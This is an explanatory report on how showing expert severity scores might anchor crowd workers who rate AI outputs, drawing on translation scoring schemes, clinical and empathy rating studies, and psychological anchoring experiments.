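# How expert severity scores anchor non-expert raters of AI outputs

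## Severity scores, non-expert raters and anchoring

A severity score is a number or ordered grade for how bad an error or harm is. Companies and researchers who evaluate AI systems collect these scores from experts, who have professional training in the subject of the output (clinicians for medical advice, professional translators for translations). They also collect scores from non-experts, usually crowd workers, who lack that training even if they have done many rating tasks. Non-experts sometimes see the experts' scores. Psychologists call it anchoring when a person's judgement moves towards a number they have just seen. When the number comes from an expert, some of that movement may be useful learning and some may be bias, and the two are hard to tell apart.

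Suppose a crowd worker is grading a chatbot's answer for harm, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). A user with a painful, swollen calf has asked whether it can wait a few days, and the chatbot has recommended rest and a cold pack. The worker finds the answer a bit thin and is inclined to enter a 2, but sees on the screen that a clinician gave it a 4, and enters a 3. The clinician may have been thinking of a blood clot, which the worker had not considered, or may have misread the question. Or the worker may not have thought about the clinician at all, and drifted upwards because there was a 4 on the screen.

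The worker's position is only partly invented. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relayed a TechCrunch report, Google told GlobalLogic in December 2024 that raters should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. GlobalLogic is an outsourcing firm whose contractors rate the outputs of Google's Gemini models. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, an account of a Guardian investigation, describes a rater under pressure to work faster on material that included chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and puts the raters' pay at $16 to $21 an hour. Google replied that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. That may be so, but a score displayed to raters could distort that measurement.

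The clinician's score of 4 shown on the screen is hypothetical. No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of showing experts' severity scores to non-experts who are grading AI outputs. The evidence has to come from related cases, some of them only loosely related.

### Why evaluators use non-experts

Non-experts are used mostly because trained raters are expensive and scarce. Translation has some of the clearest cost estimates. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Error Span Annotation* that raters trained in detailed error marking can cost twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers who give only an overall score. Error marking is also slower, so each rated segment (a sentence or a paragraph) can cost up to about ten times as much. They add that the need for trained raters rules the method out for some languages.

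Medical ratings take a lot of expert labour too. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, *First, do NOHARM*) recruited 29 board-certified physicians for NOHARM, a benchmark that tests AI systems on real questions from physicians to specialists. The physicians rated 4,249 possible clinical actions across 100 base cases, with three ratings per action, for a total of 12,747. The team then had a language model match each AI system's answers to the physicians' ratings, because manual review cannot keep pace with new releases.

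Evaluators also once used crowd workers because they seemed good enough. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, pointed out that the studies behind this belief used older, weaker translation systems and might not carry over to newer ones. Anyone who reads both languages can see that a garbled sentence is bad, but they may miss one wrong legal term in a fluent sentence. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, found that crowd workers ranked strong systems quite differently from professional translators. The same presumably applies to chatbots, whose remaining medical errors are unlikely to be the ones a layperson would catch.

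An evaluator may be able to afford a few hundred scores from clinicians but not a hundred thousand. If showing those scores to crowd workers makes them rate more like clinicians, the evaluator gets some clinical judgement at the crowd's price. Expert scores can also serve a more modest purpose, calibration, which means bringing raters' use of a scale into line with a standard. Two workers can notice the same flaw and think it equally bad, yet one writes 2 and the other 4 because nobody has shown them what a 4 looks like.

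### What a severity score looks like

The dominant scheme for classifying errors in machine translation is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which grew out of two EU projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. An MQM rater does not start with a number. The rater highlights each error, chooses a category for it (mistranslation, omission, grammar and so on) and a severity level, and the points then follow from a fixed table. Freitag and colleagues used these:

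| Grade | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A reviewer's preference, not an error | 0 |
| Minor | A noticeable flaw that would not mislead the reader | 1 (0.1 for punctuation) |
| Major | An error that may confuse or mislead, because it changes the meaning or sits somewhere prominent | 5 |
| Non-translation | A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors | 25 |

A sentence with one major mistranslation, two minor grammar errors and a stray space before a comma would score 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, so the worst possible score is 25, and the final score is the average across all raters. Punctuation errors can still count as major when they change the meaning. For example, removing the comma from "Let's eat, grandma" changes it from an invitation to grandma into a suggestion to eat her.

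The point values are practical choices, not measurements of how much damage each error does. The MQM standard recommended 10 for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and settled on 5, against 1 for a minor error, because it gave the best balance between ranking translation systems stably and telling them apart. *Preliminary Stage*, a page of an online MQM tutorial, gives default multipliers of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and severe errors, but leaves the project manager to adapt the scheme to the job, since an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another. Freitag and colleagues left out the level above major for much the same reason.

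Penalties also depend on length. Kocmi and colleagues note that if a text with two major errors appears twice in the same segment, the penalty doubles from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse. They write the penalties as negative numbers but also collect an overall score from 0 to 100 on which higher is better, so readers can't assume which way a scale runs. A non-expert who sees only a "5" from an MQM rater is seeing one professional's choice of severity level, converted to a number by a table that its designers tuned for ranking systems.

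The clinical scale that Wu and colleagues used combines whether an action is appropriate with how much harm a mistake could do. Their physicians rated possible actions, such as prescribing opioids for the pain of a simple urinary infection, from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means that a good answer should recommend the action, 3 or less means that it should not, and 4 to 6 is uncertain. The potential harm increases with distance from 5, from mild at 3 and 7 to moderate at 2 and 8 and severe at 1 and 9. Severe harm could therefore result if the chatbot leaves out an action scored 9 or if the patient gets one scored 1.

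A lay rater could not interpret a 9 on this scale without the scale descriptors, the words that define each point. (Many researchers also call these words "anchors".) The physicians' scores are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues describe judgements of severe harm as inherently noisy, and they counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians had independently rated it severe; otherwise they lowered the grade by one tier. The clinician's 4 in the opening case is one person's score and had no such check.

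### How the number reaches the rater

An expert's score can get to a non-expert by four routes.

- Before the job starts, the worker studies scored training examples: answers that a clinician has already graded, perhaps with reasons. The worker then rates new answers without help.
- During the job, a scored reference sits beside the output. This is another answer to the same question, together with the grade that an expert gave it.
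- The score, or a mark such as a highlighted error with its severity, sits on the very item that the worker has to rate, as in the opening case.
- The worker rates first and gets feedback afterwards, in the form of the expert's score for the answer just rated.

The official guidance for MQM already leaves room for training of this kind. As Freitag and colleagues summarise it, organisers may add worked examples to the instructions and may check raters' competence on a calibration set, a batch of texts with known errors. (Freitag and colleagues kept their own instructions short, because their raters were professionals who had used MQM before.)

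Kocmi and colleagues' method also puts marks on the item. Raters first highlight the errors they find, then choose an overall score with the highlights still in view. The researchers acknowledge that this primes raters, and they intend it to, because they expect more accurate scores. But the raters make the marks themselves, so the method provides evidence about how visible marks affect scores, not about deference to an expert.

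How a worker can use an expert's score depends largely on how the score reaches them. If it is shown on the item being rated, the worker can copy it without reading the answer. A training example or scored reference concerns a different answer, so the worker has to work out why that answer got a 4 and whether the new one has the same fault. Feedback arrives after the worker has rated the answer, so it affects only later ratings unless the platform allows revisions.

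### Anchoring, learning and deference

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, the experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants judged whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

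Tversky and Kahneman attributed the result to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from a number, move in the right direction and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the problem written as 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and 2,250 among those who saw it start with 8 × 7 × 6, apparently because each group had built on the first few steps. A worker who sees no expert score may therefore still rate from some starting point, such as the grade they gave the previous answer.

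The number on the wheel has no bearing on the United Nations, so any movement of an estimate towards it is a mistake. A clinician's score of 4 is evidence of how harmful a medical answer is, and a worker who ignored it would lose useful information. Tversky and Kahneman called such mental shortcuts economical and usually effective. Here, anchoring means only that a rating moves towards the number, and it counts as bias when the rating moves further than the information in the number warrants.

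The same movement can have at least two sensible causes. The worker may learn from the 4 that this scale treats a missed warning as serious, and may then grade later answers more strictly, including those without an expert score. Or the worker may defer to the clinician as someone who knows more. In that case, the worker need not have learned anything about calves or clots and may return to lenient grades once the clinician's scores disappear, but deferring probably still improves the rating of this one answer.

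Nobody can tell from a single move from 2 to 3 which of these happened, or whether the move was the right size. If most clinicians would give this answer a 4 or a 5, while lay workers' scores would scatter across the whole scale, the worker should have moved further and the 3 is too low. If this clinician had misread the question, the 2 was more accurate. The move covers half the distance to the clinician's score. Researchers who study how people take advice call that share the "weight of advice"; here it is called the pull.

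An experimenter has to manipulate the expert score to separate the possible explanations for its effect on workers. Removing the score shows whether any learning lasts. Attributing it to a novice or a random draw shows whether workers care where it came from. Making it wrong on purpose exposes over-reliance, which means accepting a supplied score even when it is wrong. If a study shows workers only correct expert scores and reports that their ratings improved, its results can't show whether they understood the scores or copied them.

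### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how closely the raters' scores match one another, while accuracy is how closely they match the severity they are meant to measure. If five workers see the clinician's score of 4 and all enter 4, they agree perfectly, but they are all wrong if the answer was harmless.

Apparent agreement also depends on how it is counted. Wu and colleagues followed an established method for medical panels and counted three physicians as agreeing if their scores fell within a three-point span. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement. All three scores favour the action, but they represent mild, moderate and severe harm from leaving it out.

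For numeric scores, researchers often summarise agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Suppose the same five workers grade a hundred answers. Their scores will vary, partly because some answers are worse than others and partly because the workers differ in strictness or have lapses of attention. The ICC is roughly the share of that variation that comes from differences between the answers. An ICC near 1 means the workers hardly differ on any given answer, while one near 0 means the grade depends almost entirely on who gave it. Some versions of the ICC count it as disagreement when one worker is always a point stricter than the others, and other versions ignore a constant gap like this. The ICC also depends on which answers are graded. If all hundred are about equally harmful, it will be low even among careful workers, because little of the variation can come from the answers.

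Displayed scores can raise the ICC without adding knowledge. When all five workers lean towards the same clinician's grades, that clinician's opinions, including mistakes, appear in the data as differences between answers.

Accuracy is also hard to test, because severity can be measured only by human judgement. Evaluators generally take expert scores as the standard, and Freitag and colleagues called their professionals' MQM ratings "platinum". If the same clinician supplies both the standard and the score shown to workers, any move towards that score counts as a gain in accuracy, even if the clinician was wrong. A fair test needs a second set of experts who haven't seen the first set's scores, and whose own scores the workers haven't seen. Careful studies already take similar precautions among their own experts. Wu and colleagues' physicians rated without seeing one another's scores, and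 Freitag and colleagues used separate pools of translators for their two professional rating methods.

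## How specialists and non-experts rate when neither sees the other's scores

The effect of showing a worker an expert's score depends on what the worker would have entered without it. Crowd workers have little to learn from clinicians' scores if their own unaided scores already match. They have more to learn if their scores vary widely or are nearly all too lenient, provided that the clinicians' scores are trustworthy. Most of the evidence below covers only one of the two groups, and the one study that compares them directly is about empathy rather than harm.

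### Crowd workers and experts on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, took 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one side describes a personal problem and the other tries to help. Each dataset has its own questions, 21 across all four, such as how far a reply would make the person feel understood, or whether the supporter turned the conversation to themselves. Crowd workers answered these questions, and three communication experts, all among the paper's authors, independently answered them on the same scales.

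The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. The weighting makes a two-point gap count four times as much as a one-point gap. The ranges below run from the question with the lowest agreement in each dataset to the one with the highest.

| Dataset | Conversations | Crowd raters per conversation | Scale | Kappa, experts with one another (median pair) | Kappa, crowd with experts |
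|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Chats between crowd workers | 2 | 1 to 5 | 0.28 to 0.53 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health, with replies | 1, with up to an hour's training | 3 grades | 0.29 to 0.76 | 0.37 to 0.70 |
| Perceived Empathy | Accounts of a personal situation, with written replies | 2 to 4 | 1 to 7 | 0.55 to 0.77 | 0.14 to 0.34 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about a problem at work | 2 to 11, with worked examples | 1 to 5 | 0.39 to 0.70 | 0.12 to 0.43 |

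Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper reports the crowd-expert kappas inconsistently. Its text gives a range of 0.1 to 0.63 and its discussion a median of 0.20, but the question-by-question results range from 0.12 to 0.70, with a median of 0.33.) Even 0.33 probably overstates how well an individual worker agrees with the experts, because the crowd's score was usually an average of several people and Kumar and colleagues compared it with the middle score of the three experts, so some individual error cancelled out.

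The experts agreed most on things a reader can point to in the text, such as practical advice (0.77) or a question that invites the person to say more (0.69). They agreed much less on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29).

The crowd workers also erred mostly upward, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Three of the 21 questions are about faults, where a higher rating is less favourable, but at least 15 of the 18 differences must still be lenient. One Reddit reply included the question, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts all called this a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings, partly because it put the job of support back on that person. The crowd worker gave it the top grade. In another conversation, the supporter remarked that we all wish things were different. The experts read this as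 dismissive, while four crowd workers each read it differently, one as validation.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions, though they acknowledge that the workers may have made less effort. If workers are equally generous to chatbots, clinicians' severity scores will mostly push them towards harsher grades. Whether they are is very uncertain, since people wrote all of these replies and nobody was rating harm.

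The experts were also not clearly right. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had shared their problems rated the replies too, and on six of the nine questions the crowd's ratings matched theirs more closely than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both the crowd's ratings and the recipients'. But the experts may also have had an idea of good support that the recipients didn't share.

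### Where non-experts disagree about harm

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 crowd workers to rate the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The prompts are requests a user might send to an AI system, and the workers saw only the requests, not any answers. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, at harm levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers selected the 150 from these versions, taking nearly two-thirds from levels 0.4 to 0.6 to focus on borderline cases.

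The workers disagreed most about prompts written at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One contentious prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that might come from a researcher or from someone at risk.

Some of this pattern follows from the limits of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings that average 90 can't have a standard deviation above 30, while ratings that average 50 can have one as high as 50. The instructions also defined both ends of the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of 0 and one about trafficking children as the example of 100. Workers had no example of a 50, and the researchers told them to fill in the middle according to their own values. So the workers did see two scored examples, but hardly anyone would dispute those scores. A clinician's score would presumably have the most influence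 in the middle, where the workers had the least guidance.

The workers' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included trait interactions, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Workers who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated, male or liberal workers tended to give lower ones. An evaluator therefore couldn't predict a worker's ratings well from a recruitment form. PluriHarms has no expert ratings, so it can't show which workers were too lenient. Li and colleagues wouldn't frame the question that way, because they treat much of the disagreement as a legitimate difference in values.

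### Whether there is a settled judgement to move

A rating reflects someone's values only if they have a view on the matter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that raters always do. They discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's ratings, but the argument applies to rating tasks generally. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, often just to cooperate. Other people have relevant views but no ready answer, so they put one together from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues think both are likely when someone has to score the harm in an unfamiliar request.

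The researchers' most striking evidence is a 100-point difference between one worker's ratings of two similar requests in the PluriHarms data. The worker gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The danger is much the same in both, so the researchers conclude that the worker was responding to the wording.

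But that is one worker and one pair of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found only three pairs in PluriHarms that they considered equivalent, which gave them 281 comparisons. Workers were fairly steady most of the time. Their two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons, though a sizable 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

The bigger problem is that no worker in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Someone who lost concentration, or briefly forgot which end of the scale meant "harmful", could also score two similarly worded prompts 100 and 0. To attribute the gap to wording, the researchers would need to know how often ratings jump when the wording stays the same. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among workers who passed attention checks, but a worker can pass those and still slip on one prompt out of 150. About 13% of participants also gave inconsistent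 scores in a small survey that made minimal changes to the wording, though the researchers acknowledge that it was not a controlled experiment.

A second dataset, PRISM, does contain repeats. One of its raters scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, a spread that differences in wording can't explain. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. But they picked these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so we can't use the 25 to estimate how common the problem is. They also based that judgment on their own view that nobody could have a preference about such bland exchanges. And PRISM's raters scored how good a reply was, rather than how harmful.

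In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the workers gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and dropping the inconsistent workers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the pooled ratings too permissive. But the gap may have a simpler explanation, because a worker who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

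So the evidence supports a weaker claim than theirs, that a sizeable minority of ratings change for reasons that have little to do with harm. It remains unclear how often the cause is wording, carelessness or the lack of any opinion. Whatever the cause, these changes matter for research on anchoring, because some workers who enter a 2, see a clinician's 4 and then enter a 3 would have entered a 3 the second time without seeing the 4.

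### How far clinicians agree

Three psychiatrists who rated chatbots' answers about mental health mostly did not agree with one another, which weakens the case for showing an expert's score to crowd workers because their ratings are noisy. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the psychiatrists scored 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, ADHD and other conditions. They rated each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight scales, including the severity of potential harm, with a written descriptor for every point on each scale. Before they started, they spent 90 minutes together on practice ratings and discussed where they differed. The study had no non-expert raters, but its experts did the task this report is about, scoring AI outputs for severity.

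The three psychiatrists' ICC for severity was 0.186, which means that less than a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICC to only 0.41. The ICC may be low partly because the answers were fairly safe. The psychiatrists' average severity scores ran from 3.94 to 4.73, where 5 means no foreseeable harm, so there may have been little real variation to detect.

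Random slips can't account for all of the disagreement, though. Across all eight scales, the most lenient psychiatrist, Rater A, averaged 4.19 and the strictest, Rater C, averaged 3.64. Jafari and colleagues put this gap at 1.248 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is large by the usual conventions. But Rater C was not the strictest on severity. On that scale a higher score means less harm, and Rater C gave the highest scores of the three. (In discussing Rater C, Jafari and colleagues mistakenly treat a high severity score as meaning more harm, contrary to their own rubric.) Correcting for Rater C's overall strictness would therefore have moved the severity scores in the wrong direction.

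The widest gap was on a scale for boundaries and disclaimers, where Rater C scored 332 of the 360 answers at 2. Of the 170 answers that Rater A scored 4, Rater C scored 163 at 2. In an interview, Rater C explained that they gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

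Jafari and colleagues see this disagreement as a clash between coherent clinical philosophies, which more training could not resolve. They may be right about the philosophies, but the rubric probably contributed too. Its descriptor for a 2 begins with the lack of a disclaimer and its descriptor for a 4 includes recommending professional care when warranted, so an answer that recommends a therapist but has no AI disclaimer fits part of each. With only three psychiatrists, it is also hard to tell a school of thought from one person's habits.

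The psychiatrists also rated likelihood, the probability that a user would act on the harmful content. Lethal advice buried under caveats should score badly on severity and better on likelihood, but the two sets of scores correlated at 0.914. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were going by an overall impression of risk. The scales probably contributed to the correlation, because an answer with nothing harmful in it gets a 5 on both. Still, a worker who sees one of these severity scores can't assume that it measures severity alone.

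Results from the NOHARM benchmark seem to show the opposite. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance in the physicians' ratings. For 84% of the ratings, the three physicians either gave identical scores or one differed from the other two by a single point. However, the two studies measured quite different things.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the experts rated | Whole chatbot answers | Single clinical actions, such as ordering a urine test |
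| Raters | The same three psychiatrists throughout | Three physicians per action, from a panel of 29 |
| Scale | 1 to 5, with severity separate from seven other qualities | 1 to 9, with appropriateness and harm combined |
| Measure of agreement | ICC | Share of actions on which all three scores fell within a three-point span |
| Result | 0.186 for severity | 95.5%, for appropriate and inappropriate actions |

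The counting rule accounts for some of the contrast. It is generous, counting three ratings as agreement if they fall within a three-point span. Three physicians scoring at random on a nine-point scale would still meet it only 19% of the time, so the 95.5% reflects real agreement. On a five-point scale, random scores would meet it 52% of the time. Rater A's 4 and Rater C's 2 would count as agreement whenever the third psychiatrist gave a 2, 3 or 4. The 95.5% also leaves out actions the panel considered uncertain, where one would expect the most disagreement.

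The material also made agreement easier. Wu and colleagues kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended care. They then had language models propose good and bad actions for each case, which gave the physicians plenty of clear-cut items to rate. Whether to order a urine test for a suspected infection is also a narrower question than whether a chatbot has replied well to someone in despair. The physicians also agreed well (kappa 0.78) on an even narrower question, whether an AI's answer had included a given action. Similarly, the empathy experts agreed most about things they could point to.

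When a clinician scores a narrow question with an established answer, most colleagues would therefore probably give the same score. On a broader question, the score may reflect the clinician's own standard as well as their knowledge, and a worker who sees only the number can't tell how much each contributed. A crowd worker who saw Rater C's 2 for boundaries might reasonably conclude that the chatbot had overstepped into diagnosis, when it had only failed to say that it was an AI. If all the workers see the same score, they may all adopt the same rule. Averaging the experts' scores first would not necessarily help. The average of Rater A's 4 and Rater C's 2 is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still a little too directive, and neither psychiatrist had described the answer that way.

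## How a displayed number moves a rating, and how the movement is measured

A worker who sees a clinician's 4 and enters a 3 may be responding to the clinician's judgement or only to the number. An experimenter can isolate the number's effect by showing people a number that reflects nobody's judgement. Lewinson and Katz (2020) did this in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring*, although their participants rated the severity of a patient's pain rather than an AI output.

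### A random number and a pain rating

Lewinson and Katz recruited 516 crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 385. Everyone read about Steve, who shattered a leg in a car crash, still has chronic pain and needs a cane, and rated his pain on a typical day from 0 (no pain) to 10 (worst possible pain). Before rating, two groups spun an on-screen wheel numbered 0 to 10, which the researchers had rigged to stop at 8 for one group and at 2 for the other. These workers also said whether Steve's pain was higher than, lower than or equal to the number. One control group spun a wheel of letters, and another rated Steve's pain without spinning a wheel.

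The median rating was 8 among workers who spun an 8, 6 among those who spun a 2, and 7 in both control groups. Workers who spun a 2 gave lower ratings than either control group. Those who spun an 8 gave higher ratings than the letter-wheel group, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the group with no wheel (P = .325). The experiment is therefore better evidence that a low number lowers ratings than that a high number raises them.

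The published counts reveal more than the medians do. (The means below come from the same counts.)

| Rating entered | After an 8 | After a 2 | After a letter | No wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 23% | 33% | 25% | 15% |
| 6 or 7 | 24% | 45% | 46% | 51% |
| 8 | 39% | 16% | 18% | 23% |
| 9 or 10 | 15% | 7% | 12% | 11% |
| Mean | 7.08 | 6.04 | 6.59 | 6.90 |

After spinning an 8, workers entered exactly 8 about twice as often as the controls did, with most of the increase coming from fewer 6s and 7s. That looks more like copying than a general upward drift. Lewinson and Katz acknowledge that inattentive workers may have repeated the last number they saw. Only three workers copied the 2, presumably because it isn't a believable rating for a man with Steve's injuries, but ratings in the group that spun a 2 still shifted down.

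After rating, workers said whether they thought the wheel had influenced them, and most said no. Among those who said yes, the median ratings were again 8 after the wheel showed an 8 and 6 after it showed a 2. Among those who said no, the four groups did not differ significantly (P = .07). Lewinson and Katz conclude that the effect appeared only in people who believed the number had influenced them.

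A rating platform probably can't find the affected ratings just by asking raters whether the number influenced them. Someone who spun an 8 and entered an 8 may say yes because the numbers match, whatever made them choose it, a possibility that Lewinson and Katz raise themselves. A P value of .07 is also weak evidence that the number had no effect on the people who said no. Of the 102 workers who spun a letter, 17 said that it had influenced their rating, although a letter has no obvious way to raise a pain rating. Earlier experiments by Wilson and colleagues, which Lewinson and Katz cite, found anchoring even in people who denied it.

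The researchers also excluded workers who misreported the number they had spun. This check is sensible, but it removes some of the people who were least attentive to the number, so the effect may be smaller among workers who aren't screened this way.

### Three measures

Researchers have three common ways to put a size on the movement, and each needs something different from the experiment.

| Measure | Formula | What the design must include |
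|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index | (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor) | Two groups that see different numbers for the same item, with chance deciding who sees which |
| Weight on advice | (final rating − initial rating) / (advice − initial rating) | Each person's rating before and after seeing the score, and a score that differs from the first rating |
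| Pull between groups | (anchored mean − control mean) / (anchor − control mean) | A randomly assigned group that sees no number, and an anchor well away from that group's mean |

A result of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means people adopted it completely. If high and low anchors pull equally hard, the anchoring index and the pull between groups should be about the same.

These measures can give very different results, even for a single experiment. With medians, the anchoring index for Steve's pain is (8 − 6) / (8 − 2), or 0.33, but a median on a whole-number scale usually moves by a full point or not at all. With means, the index is 0.17. The pull is also about 0.17 for each number when the no-wheel group is the control, but with the letter-wheel group it is 0.12 for the 2 and 0.35 for the 8. The estimate for the 8 varies more because 8 is so close to what people would have said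 anyway that a small chance difference between control groups changes the result a lot. With medians, the pull of the 8 would be (8 − 7) / (8 − 7), or 1, as though everyone had copied the wheel.

In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman first have a calibration group make the estimates without an anchor. They then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, so that the anchors aren't too close to the unaided answers. This works well for estimating the length of a river. On a five-point severity scale, however, most workers might give an answer a 2, and the 15th percentile could also be a 2. The experimenter would then have to choose items with more spread-out unaided ratings.

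An experimenter can calculate weight on advice for each person without a control group. In the opening case, the worker went from 2 to 3 after seeing the clinician's 4, so the weight is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 0.5. If the worker had started at 3, a second rating of 3 or 4 would have given a weight of 0 or 1, with no value in between possible. If the worker had started at 4, the weight would have been undefined because the denominator would be zero. The measure also treats every change as a response to the advice, though some workers change their ratings for no good reason. An experimenter can check for this by having another group rate twice without seeing a score.

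A harder problem is that asking for a first rating may change how people respond to the score. Lewinson and Katz had their no-wheel group reread the story, spin an 8 and rate Steve again, and the median stayed at 7. Because 7 is already close to 8, this result alone proves little. But Lewinson and Katz also describe an experiment by Riva and colleagues in which 423 health professionals read about a patient with a headache. Those who rated the pain before learning the patient's rating mostly kept their own or changed it too little. Those who learned the patient's rating first tended to agree with it. A worker's first rating can evidently serve as an anchor too. Weight on advice may therefore understate the effect of a clinician's score on a platform that shows it from the start.

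### Why the number has an effect

Psychologists have argued for decades about what causes anchoring, and the size of the effect doesn't show which explanation is right. The explanations matter to an evaluator because they lead to different predictions about what else will change along with the rating and what would reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes this adjustment as a loop. A person checks whether the anchor is plausible. If it isn't, they move a step away from it and check again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose a worker would accept either a 2 or a 3 for the chatbot's advice about the swollen calf. The worker would step down to a 3 after seeing a clinician's 4, but step up to a 2 after seeing a 1. Workers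 who are unsure accept a wider range of grades, so they should stop sooner and end up closer to the anchor. Workers with less time to think should also end up closer to it, because they can take fewer steps.

Röseler and colleagues tested the prediction about time in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect in any of them. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some figure. Half of them had only two minutes for 30 rivers. Across the six rivers used in the analysis, the gap between estimates after high and low anchors was 1,629 km for the people given two minutes and 1,507 km for the others, a difference well within chance. Röseler and colleagues therefore want to discard the current version of the model. They acknowledge that the time limit may just have made people adjust faster, but that explanation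 is less convincing after four studies with different tasks and limits found no effect. They still think some other adjustment model is the best hope for explaining anchoring.

Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), raised a different objection to adjustment. People also move towards plausible anchors, which they have no obvious reason to adjust away from. Strack and Mussweiler proposed a process called selective accessibility, in which people test whether the anchor could be right. This brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and those facts are then the easiest to recall when people make their own estimate. A worker who wonders whether the calf answer could be a 4 might think about how long the patient would wait and what might be causing the swelling, so the worker's reasons would change along with the number. If the displayed score were a 1, the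 same worker might instead think of sore calves that get better with rest.

To test this, Strack and Mussweiler asked students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres, and then asked them to estimate its height or its width. Other students got similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions were about the same dimension, estimates were 1.75 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one. When the second question was about the other dimension, the gap was only 0.24 standard deviations. If people had simply kept the number in mind, it should have affected both estimates about equally. Facts that came to mind about the gate's height, however, would help little in judging its width. By the same reasoning, a clinician's score for harm should have much less effect on a worker's rating for grammar.

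The study had only eight students in each condition, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified, citing Harris and colleagues' failed replications of a key result and further contrary evidence from Bahník. One of the theory's practical predictions does have some support. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) reduced anchoring in two studies by having people consider the opposite, which should bring to mind facts that the anchor had led them to overlook. A rating platform could apply this by asking workers why the clinician's score might be wrong before they enter their own. But looking for reasons to reject a good score may also make a worker's rating worse.

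According to Frederick and Mochon's theory of scale distortion, a displayed score changes how a worker uses the scale, not the worker's opinion of the answer. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises the theory as the idea that large numbers feel even larger after people consider a small one. A worker who has just seen a 1 might feel that a 3 is harsh and enter a 2, even though their opinion of the answer is the same as it would have been without the 1. If so, the displayed score should change the worker's numbers but not their written comments or their answer to a yes-or-no question about whether the advice is safe to follow. Clear descriptors for every grade should reduce the effect, since they leave less room for the meaning of a 3 to shift.

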